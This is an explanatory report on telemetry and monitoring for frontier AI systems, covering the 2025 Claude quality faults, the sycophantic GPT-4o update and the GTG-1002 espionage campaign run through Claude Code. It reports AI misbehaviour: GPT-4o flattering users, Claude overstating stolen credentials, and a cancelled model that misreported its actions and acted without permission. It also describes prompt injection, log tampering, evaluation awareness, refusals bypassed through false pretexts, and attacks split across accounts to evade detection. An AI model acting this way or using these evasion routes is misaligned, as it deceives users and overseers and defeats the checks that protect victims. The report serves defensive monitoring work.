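# Telemetry signals for the safety and security of frontier AI systems

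## What telemetry is and how to judge a signal

Telemetry is the records that a system produces automatically while it runs, collected to monitor the system or investigate it later. For a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models, together with the software around it), these records include the requests people send, the text the model returns, the commands it runs, logins and network connections. A signal is a measurement taken from telemetry that gives evidence for or against the system being in a particular state. For example, log entries for failed commands are telemetry, and a doubling of the failure rate since yesterday's update is a signal because it is evidence that the update broke something.

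People watch these records for two kinds of signal. Safety-critical signals help show whether the system behaves as intended when no attacker is involved. For example, a faulty update may have made its answers worse, or the model may be pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Security-critical signals help show whether someone is attacking, stealing or misusing the system, or using it to attack others. Stealing doesn't require a break-in, because someone with ordinary access can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

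The same number can bear on both safety and security. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier (a smaller model that labels text or actions, for example as dangerous or harmless) reviews commands before they run. Anthropic warns in its customer documentation that a partial outage of this classifier can appear in the log as more blocked commands. So a jump in blocks could mean an attack, a misbehaving agent or a broken classifier. Whether an incident is a matter of safety or security also depends on who is observing it. If an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted, the incident is a safety failure for its developer and an intrusion for the victim.

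### One session, layer by layer

An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes the company's software reject 29 February as a date. The agent reads some files, runs the tests, edits a function, runs the tests again and saves the change to the company's code host. This takes perhaps ten minutes and leaves records in seven layers.

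The first signals come from the account. Before the programmer types anything, the agent's developer has an email address, a payment method, an internet address and a login time, which it can use to connect sessions that look unrelated individually. How much of this reaches the customer's own log depends on how the programmer connects. According to Anthropic's documentation, each event that Claude Code exports includes the programmer's email and account identifier if they logged in with a Claude account. If they connect with an API key (a secret string that programs use to log in) or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the event identifies only the installation and the session.

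Another kind of telemetry is the text of prompts and outputs, including the request about 29 February, the files the agent feeds to the model, and the replies. By default, a customer's Claude Code log holds only the length of each prompt and reply, and an administrator has to turn on content logging.

Before it answers or acts, the model may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. There it might weigh whether to repair the date function or just delete the failing test, and a safety team would want to know which it decides on. Anthropic leaves this reasoning out of the replies that customers can log, and redacts it from the raw requests and responses that they can choose to record.

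A tool call is a request by the model to run a command, fetch a page, send a message or use other software. The default Claude Code record of a call gives the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how large the input and result were. It also shows whether a person, a script or an automatic setting approved the call, but it does not include the command. The record of a two-second shell command that succeeded could look the same whether the command ran a test or uploaded a password file. To tell them apart, a customer has to turn on a more detailed setting and then protect a log full of sensitive material.

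Activations are the internal numbers a model computes to produce each word. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. Only someone who runs the model can attach one. Storing all the activations would be impractical, so operators usually keep only the probe's score after the session.

The computer that runs the agent's commands keeps its own host and network records of programs started, files changed and connections opened. Companies often place agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything else. The sandbox's edge is a good place to log, since an agent fixing a date bug has little reason to contact an unknown server. Security teams search these records for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as a file, an address or an account name. They often describe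 what they find using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Host records also cover activity missing from the agent's own log, because Claude Code does not pass its export settings on to the programs it launches.

Finally, saving the change to the code host requires a credential. Control-plane and identity logs record who created, changed or gained access to accounts, credentials and computing resources. Anthropic explains that in a session started by a programmer, Claude Code has no service account of its own, and its commands and edits appear under the programmer's identity. An investigator with only those logs would struggle to tell the programmer's actions from the agent's.

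No single party holds all of this. In the table, the cloud host is a company that rents out the machines the model or agent runs on, and a third party is any outside service the agent contacts.

| Layer | Model developer | Customer | Cloud host | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Direct customers | Its own staff | Customers who buy through it | Payment firm: the payment |
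| Prompt and output | Yes, within its retention terms | Yes, if it logs them | If it serves the model, within its terms | Only text the agent sends it |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Often hidden or summarised | Depends on its agreement with the developer | No |
| Tool calls | Calls and results that pass through the model | Yes, with detailed logging | Effects on its machines | Requests that reach it |
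| Activations | Yes, where it runs the model | Only if it runs an open model itself | Possible only where it runs the model | No |
| Host and network | Its own machines | Its own machines | Machines it rents out, mostly from outside | Traffic that reaches it |
| Identity and control plane | Its own systems | Its own systems | Cloud accounts | Logins to its service |

A developer may also be able to see a record without keeping it. Under zero-retention arrangements with some business customers, Anthropic does not store prompts and outputs unless it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If a classifier flags one of these sessions, Anthropic may hold the text for up to two years. For flagged consumer sessions, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic changed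 the terms for zero-retention customers who use its Mythos-class models, and the Fable 5 models now require retention by default as well. Customers' own records can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance feed that holds account activity for six years but captures no local sessions under zero retention. Retention matters most for slow attacks, which may begin months before anyone suspects them.

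The layer that would reveal an attack depends on the attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), divides an application built on a language model into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final answer, and matches records to 14 categories of threat. One category is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. If the programmer's project contained a file with a planted instruction to send passwords to an outside address, a monitor following this scheme would look for imperative sentences where there should only be data, retrieved documents that changed unexpectedly, and tool results with fields of the wrong type or length. None of these signs would prove an attack. Software manuals, for example, are full of imperative sentences, so a monitor that flags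 them would raise frequent false alarms.

### Tests of a signal

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Analysts who have to read the alarms care more about precision, the share of flagged events that are real. Precision depends on the monitor and also on the base rate, the share of all sessions or events in which the thing looked for is really present. With base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*:

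precision = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

These rates apply only to the activity a monitor covers, and the share of a system's activity it covers is called its coverage. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks in the sessions it covers, but covers only 60% of sessions, catches 57% of attacks overall, and fewer if attackers find the unmonitored 40%. Coverage can also change without an attack. Claude Code used to export a safety event that named the check behind certain refused actions. Anthropic has since stopped sending it and points customers to the general record of permission decisions, which does not always identify the check. A dashboard built on the old event would show zero after the upgrade, which someone might mistake for an improvement in safety.

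Time to detection is the delay between the first relevant event and the first alert that leads to a correct response. An alert that an analyst closes as a false alarm does not count as detection. A nightly review would come too late to prevent anything during the ten-minute bug fix, but it can support an investigation.

It also matters whether the observed party can influence the record. An intruder will try to hide and a model might, but a bad update won't. The chain of thought comes from the model under observation, while the tool-call log comes from the software around the model and a network log can come from a separate machine, which makes both harder, but not impossible, to shape. For example, Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn logging on or redirect it, but Anthropic documents that a project can still switch a log off unless an administrator or the user has fixed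 that setting elsewhere. A hostile project could therefore switch off a log used to monitor it. Zhang and colleagues list telemetry tampering among their attack vectors.

A model can influence a signal without tampering with it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a completely accurate log of the test can still lead to wrong predictions about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

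### Why rare events swamp good monitors

A hypothetical service has 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious. A text monitor catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even with this accuracy, it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of just under 1%. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person about 42 working weeks.

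A network monitor could be added that catches 90% of malicious sessions, has the same false positive rate and makes its errors independently of the text monitor. If analysts open only the sessions that both monitors flag, they get about 86 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Precision rises to roughly 90%, but they miss about nine more attacks than with the text monitor alone. If they open every session that either monitor flags, they catch more than 99 of the 100 attacks but also get about 20,000 false alarms.

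Odds make it easier to see where the gain comes from. The odds that a random session is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm from the text monitor is 950 times as likely in a malicious session as in a harmless one (95% divided by 0.1%), so one alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 105. An independent alarm from the network monitor multiplies the odds by another 900, raising them to about 8.6 to 1.

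Nearly all of that gain depends on the monitors being independent. Among harmless sessions, an alarm from one must make an alarm from the other no more likely, and the same must hold among malicious sessions. Suppose instead that the second monitor also reads the text, and that both react to students doing security homework. If half of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second, about 5,000 false alarms remain alongside the 86 true ones, and precision is 1.7%. The second alarm then multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by 1.8 instead of 900. Even an overlap of a tenth leaves 1,000 false alarms and a precision of about 8%. The second monitor's own false positive rate can stay at 0.1% in all these cases, so testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the problem.

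Signals from different layers are more likely to be independent, since a reused payment card and a strange network connection have few innocent causes in common. Some innocent causes do affect several layers, however. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, has legitimate reasons to write suspicious prompts, run suspicious tools and make suspicious connections. Starting from a smaller and more suspect population also improves precision. Among 10,000 sessions of which 10 are malicious, the original text monitor gives between nine and ten true alarms and about ten false ones.

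Quality faults call for a different calculation, because the events are often common and a team has to detect a change in their rate. Suppose 1% of coding sessions normally end in a failed edit and a bad update raises this to 1.5%. No single session can reveal the fault. At the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, the team needs about 7,700 sessions from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change reliably. A large service collects that many quickly, but a fault that affects one rarely used programming language takes longer to find and may never show up in the average over all users.

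### What practitioners find hard

The numbers above are invented, and real data is often missing. The broadest survey of such problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and one for a larger consortium. It gives the total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from notes to sort the participants' statements by theme. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well any monitor works,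 and its literature search ended in June 2025.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
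- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing

Participants' questions about functionality were mostly about how to monitor, and less often about what to monitor. They lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. They also found it hard to detect drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, and they lacked ground truth, meaning trustworthy labels for which outputs were right. One paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes such labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The lack of ground truth is probably the most damaging of the three problems, since nobody can calculate a true positive rate without labels. Missed attacks may never be counted, whereas false alarms eventually reach an analyst who can count them.

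The survey lists only one barrier specific to security monitoring, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour. A model might cooperate when it expects monitoring and pursue other aims when it judges the risk of detection to be low. *New Report*, NIST's own summary, lists methods for detecting such behaviour as underexplored. Placing deception under security is a little odd, because a model can deceive without any attacker, which would make deception safety-critical in the sense used above. The survey lists most other security problems, such as where to report a flaw, among the difficulties that all six categories share.

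One of those shared difficulties is partial visibility. Developers, hosts and providers each hold part of the information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Some participants were unsure what anyone should do after an anomaly turned up.

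The survey lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a problem for operational monitoring. In the bug fix, for example, the model runs in one data centre, the agent on a laptop and the code host somewhere else, each with its own clock, identifiers and storage period. When many agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

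### Shared logging formats

A common format would make it easier to join these records. The leading candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines standard ways to record and export telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI give agreed names to things like the model, the operation and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, all of these conventions were still labelled "Development" and the names could still change. The project had moved the conventions out of its core repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*.

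Companies are adopting the format anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets customers export agent traces in this format. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that connecting other products still takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of that work.

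Fields with the same name can still hold different contents. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from earlier requests, while Anthropic's excludes it, so the same heavily cached request shows far fewer input tokens on Anthropic's service. An alarm for unusual consumption that was tuned on one provider's counts would misfire on the other's. The conventions also omit prompts, outputs and tool arguments by default, because these hold personal data and can exceed storage limits. A company can therefore follow the standard exactly and find, after a prompt injection, that it never stored the injected text.

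## Quality faults in Claude and GPT-4o, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. That August, three software faults began to make Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Both were failures of what NIST calls functionality, not the result of attacks, and in both cases the company's own test results had looked fine.

### Three faults in Claude

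Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the worse answers to three bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and a fault on one kind of chip may not appear on the others.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock platform the share peaked at 0.18%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Because routing was "sticky", follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people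 got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The corruption fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for eight days.

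The third fault affected how the software chose the next token. A model computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software then picks at random among the likelier ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list on TPUs, because two parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the compiler used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault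 in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 too, although it never reproduced the fault there. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this fault or by the corruption.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month, roughly three weeks after the routing fault began. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The corruption lasted eight days. The token-selection fault lasted nine or ten days on Haiku 3.5 and about a week longer on Opus 3, where user reports again pointed to the fault. In its status record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

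In an ordinary outage on 16 June 2026, by comparison, about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed outright. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the failures began at 17:23 UTC, and the company announced an investigation at 17:29.

### Why the measurements disagreed

A misrouted request in August 2025 still produced a fluent answer, so a monitor that counts error codes from failed requests would have recorded a success. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of silent failures in AI systems, gives 24 hours to several weeks as the usual time to detect an unannounced change in a model's behaviour, and warns that such a change will not trigger error-rate alarms.

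Anthropic also tested quality with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small "canary" groups before everyone else. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied on them too heavily.

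The signal was faint, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of correctly routed requests get a bad answer, compared with 20% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.08%. To detect that increase by the standard used earlier for failed edits (5% significance, 80% power), a team would have to grade about 2.2 million answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate is 11.6%, and about 5,900 answers from each period are enough. If the team recorded which type of server produced each answer and compared the two types, it would need only about 200 answers from each.

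Complaints were the only signal that showed a real problem from the start, but they did not reveal its cause. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random degradation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with a seemingly routine load-balancing change made that day.

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff can read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Engineers need examples to reproduce a bug that appears once in a hundred requests, and in this case they mostly had to rely on the ones users chose to send.

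### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when disagreement would serve them better. OpenAI found that the GPT-4o update flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

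OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

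Before launch, the model generally did well in offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat). Results were also generally good in the A/B test, which compared the clicks, preferences and usage of a small group of users trying the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

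The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it was far from independent of the training. Its measures included thumbs-up clicks, which the training had just rewarded. A model trained this way will tend to get more of them whether or not its answers have improved.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much people prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful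 advice. By contrast, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything disliked a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic, and they preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. One explanation in the paper is that companies have already tuned their models to the level of agreement people like, so any more puts them off.

If that is right, a developer can't correct thumbs data by subtracting a fixed bias, because the bias depends on how flattering the model already is. The developer has to separately measure either sycophancy itself or what happens to the user afterwards. An experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does the latter by giving people AI feedback on their writing, then examining their revisions and the quality of the final text.

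OpenAI discovered this fault quickly. It began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear from early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company began a full rollback on Monday, and it took about a day. The fault was probably easier to see than Anthropic's because the update reached everyone within two days and a single gushing answer was enough to reveal it.

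### Signals of a change in quality

Anthropic's main remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These canary evaluations send a fixed set of questions with known answers along the same route as customers' requests, so they can catch a broken server that a laboratory test would never reach. They can't catch faults that their questions don't cover, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. They are also less likely to catch faults that affect few requests. At the early August rate, about eight of every 1,000 Sonnet 4 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers.

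Comparing results across hardware makes such faults easier to find, because it stops healthy servers from diluting the effect of bad ones. OpenAI tried this in October 2025, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and separately modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, the retention models gave this finding some support, and the team removed the machines. Such a comparison cannot detect a fault that all the machines share, such as a badly trained model.

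Customers can look for changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Each request asked for one token and the log probabilities, which show how likely each of the top candidates was under the model. These numbers vary a little between identical requests because other requests in the same batch affect them and different chips may process each request. The test therefore averages them over two periods and checks whether the averages differ by more than they would if the samples were randomly shuffled between the periods. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. At one provider, Fireworks, the test found nine likely changes across 14 services.

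Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output. It searches for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable, because a tiny change in the model can then change the answer. Both methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. Neither suits a fault that affects a small share of requests. For example, an hourly probe of Sonnet 4 in early August 2025 would have reached a misconfigured server about once every five days.

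Measuring drift in a model's outputs takes little compute, even on all traffic. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends tracking the distribution of answer lengths and how closely answers resemble a baseline. A developer can also track the refusal rate. All of these measures can也 change when users start asking different things, so a jump in refusals may mean that the model has become stricter or that more people are making harmful requests. The developer can tell which by re-running a fixed set of prompts. A model may become more sycophantic without any change in answer length or refusal rate.

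More specific counts are easier to interpret if someone knows what to count. After the corruption fault, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The Codex team traced a similar symptom, answers that switched language in mid-sentence, to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that developed more slowly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The rise did not look alarming, and staff found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when they broke the traffic down by personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78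 times that of all other traffic. A reward meant to encourage a playful style had favoured words for creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it had the same habit.

User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and in most of these cases the complaints came before the developer's own alarms. The rate of complaints is harder to use, because few people report a mediocre answer and publicity about a fault can bring in unrelated reports. The Codex team made individual reports more useful by linking each one to the hardware that had handled the conversation, and was soon sorting through more than 100 a day.

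### Whether the fixes worked

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that bad behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It has blocked at least one launch for this reason, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

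Anthropic's fixes had a more mixed result. In March 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, says the company could immediately rule out its API and the servers that run the model, where the 2025 faults had been. That suggests the checks there had improved, although Anthropic does not credit any particular one. The new faults were in the software around the model, and the company's evaluations and internal use did not reproduce them at first. As in 2025, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

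Three changes were responsible. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Its tests had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence, but the company misjudged what users would accept and reversed the change after 34 days. On 26 March it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it was doing things. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use missed the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text that it would normally have cached, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner. Tracking uncached text in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug before anyone assessed answer quality. Finally, on 16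 April, an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words reduced coding quality. Weeks of testing had shown no loss, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. An alarm on output length would not have revealed this fault, because the change was meant to shorten answers.

Customers tried to diagnose the problem themselves. LeadDev describes a widely shared analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude Code had shifted away from reading files to research a problem first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one recent change only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it. The March change to the default did reduce it. Customers who could see only the displayed text would have had trouble telling the two changes apart. Fortune (2026) reported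 that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. About seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem.

Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and slower rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It also plans to have more of its staff use the public version. The Codex team had moved all of OpenAI's internal users onto the public setup six months earlier.

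## Cyberattacks run through Claude accounts, 2025–2026

People who use a model to attack others try to hide, and they write much of the text that the model's developer records about them. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using Claude Code for cyber espionage. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that it got into a handful of them.

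### How the campaign worked

The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The copies used ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Claude also wrote files listing what it had found, so the work could resume days later or pass to another operator.

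Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and human operators did the rest. The operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was at most about 14% in either example.

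Anthropic could not watch the operators, so it inferred this split from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The estimate covers only the tactical work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. He thinks the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

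Claude often overstated its results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Investigators who read the transcripts have the same problem, because a session that ends with a list of stolen passwords may have failed. The login system's response is better evidence than Claude's summary of it, and the victim's logs are better still. Attempts are easily mistaken for successes, as when CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which is roughly the number it had targeted.

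### The signals that exposed it

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The group got around this partly by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. It also gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless, such as checking whether a password works, listing the services on a network and exporting database tables, all of which administrators do every day. A classifier that read one request at a time would have had little reason to flag them.

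Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but it has not said which measurement first triggered an alert. According to its records, Claude made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic's shorter web summary first gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected it a day later.) The amount of data going into the model was also far out of proportion to the text coming out. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than explaining something to a reader.

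A session's speed and its ratio of input to output can distinguish automated work from a conversation. They are much worse at distinguishing an attack from legitimate automated work, such as a company's agents reviewing its code overnight. As more people run agents, a fast session becomes weaker evidence of an attack.

The order of the tool calls is a more specific signal. In this campaign, a network scan was followed by a test for weaknesses, logins with newly found credentials, a search of internal databases and a bulk export. Although each step has many innocent explanations, the whole sequence has very few apart from authorised security testing when it is aimed at an organisation other than the user's own.

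A monitor can detect that sequence only if it links the sessions that contain the parts. Linking sessions can also make a weak check useful. Suppose a check flags 1% of an attacker's sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. An attacker who runs 1,000 sessions from one account will collect about ten flags, and an equally busy harmless user about one. Investigating every account with five or more flags would catch 97% of these attackers and affect only 0.4% of the busy harmless users. But if the attacker spreads the same sessions over 100 accounts that look unrelated, each account collects 0.1 flags on average, and practically none reaches five.

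Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that GTG-1002's attack had set off automated detection measures, as LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. However, the group partly evaded detection by using a network that hid its country of origin and in effect split the attack into smaller pieces. Graham said that Anthropic's systems would have flagged the activity earlier if they had recognised that the users were in China. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so the time to detection is unknown. After noticing the activity, the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

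The usage logs also contained some evidence about who was responsible. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Claude could have worked through the night, so these hours probably reflect the operators who had to approve its work. A group can fake its working hours, but Anthropic also relied on the choice of targets and on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.

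### Criticism of the report

Security teams outside Anthropic complained that they could do little with its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of failures. Without them, she argued, outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had accelerated.

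Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers only part of the criticism, because a small company with no such agreement still could not search its logs for the group's traces, and the reply did not help outsiders check the 80–90% estimate. Beaumont's point about existing tools is reassuring, because if he is right, a victim with ordinary network monitoring had a chance of catching the intrusion without knowing that an AI was behind it.

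### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger number because they knew enough about them to describe their techniques. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

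Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. The team found that 560 of them, or 67.3%, had used it to write malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one compromised system to others on the same network (lateral movement).

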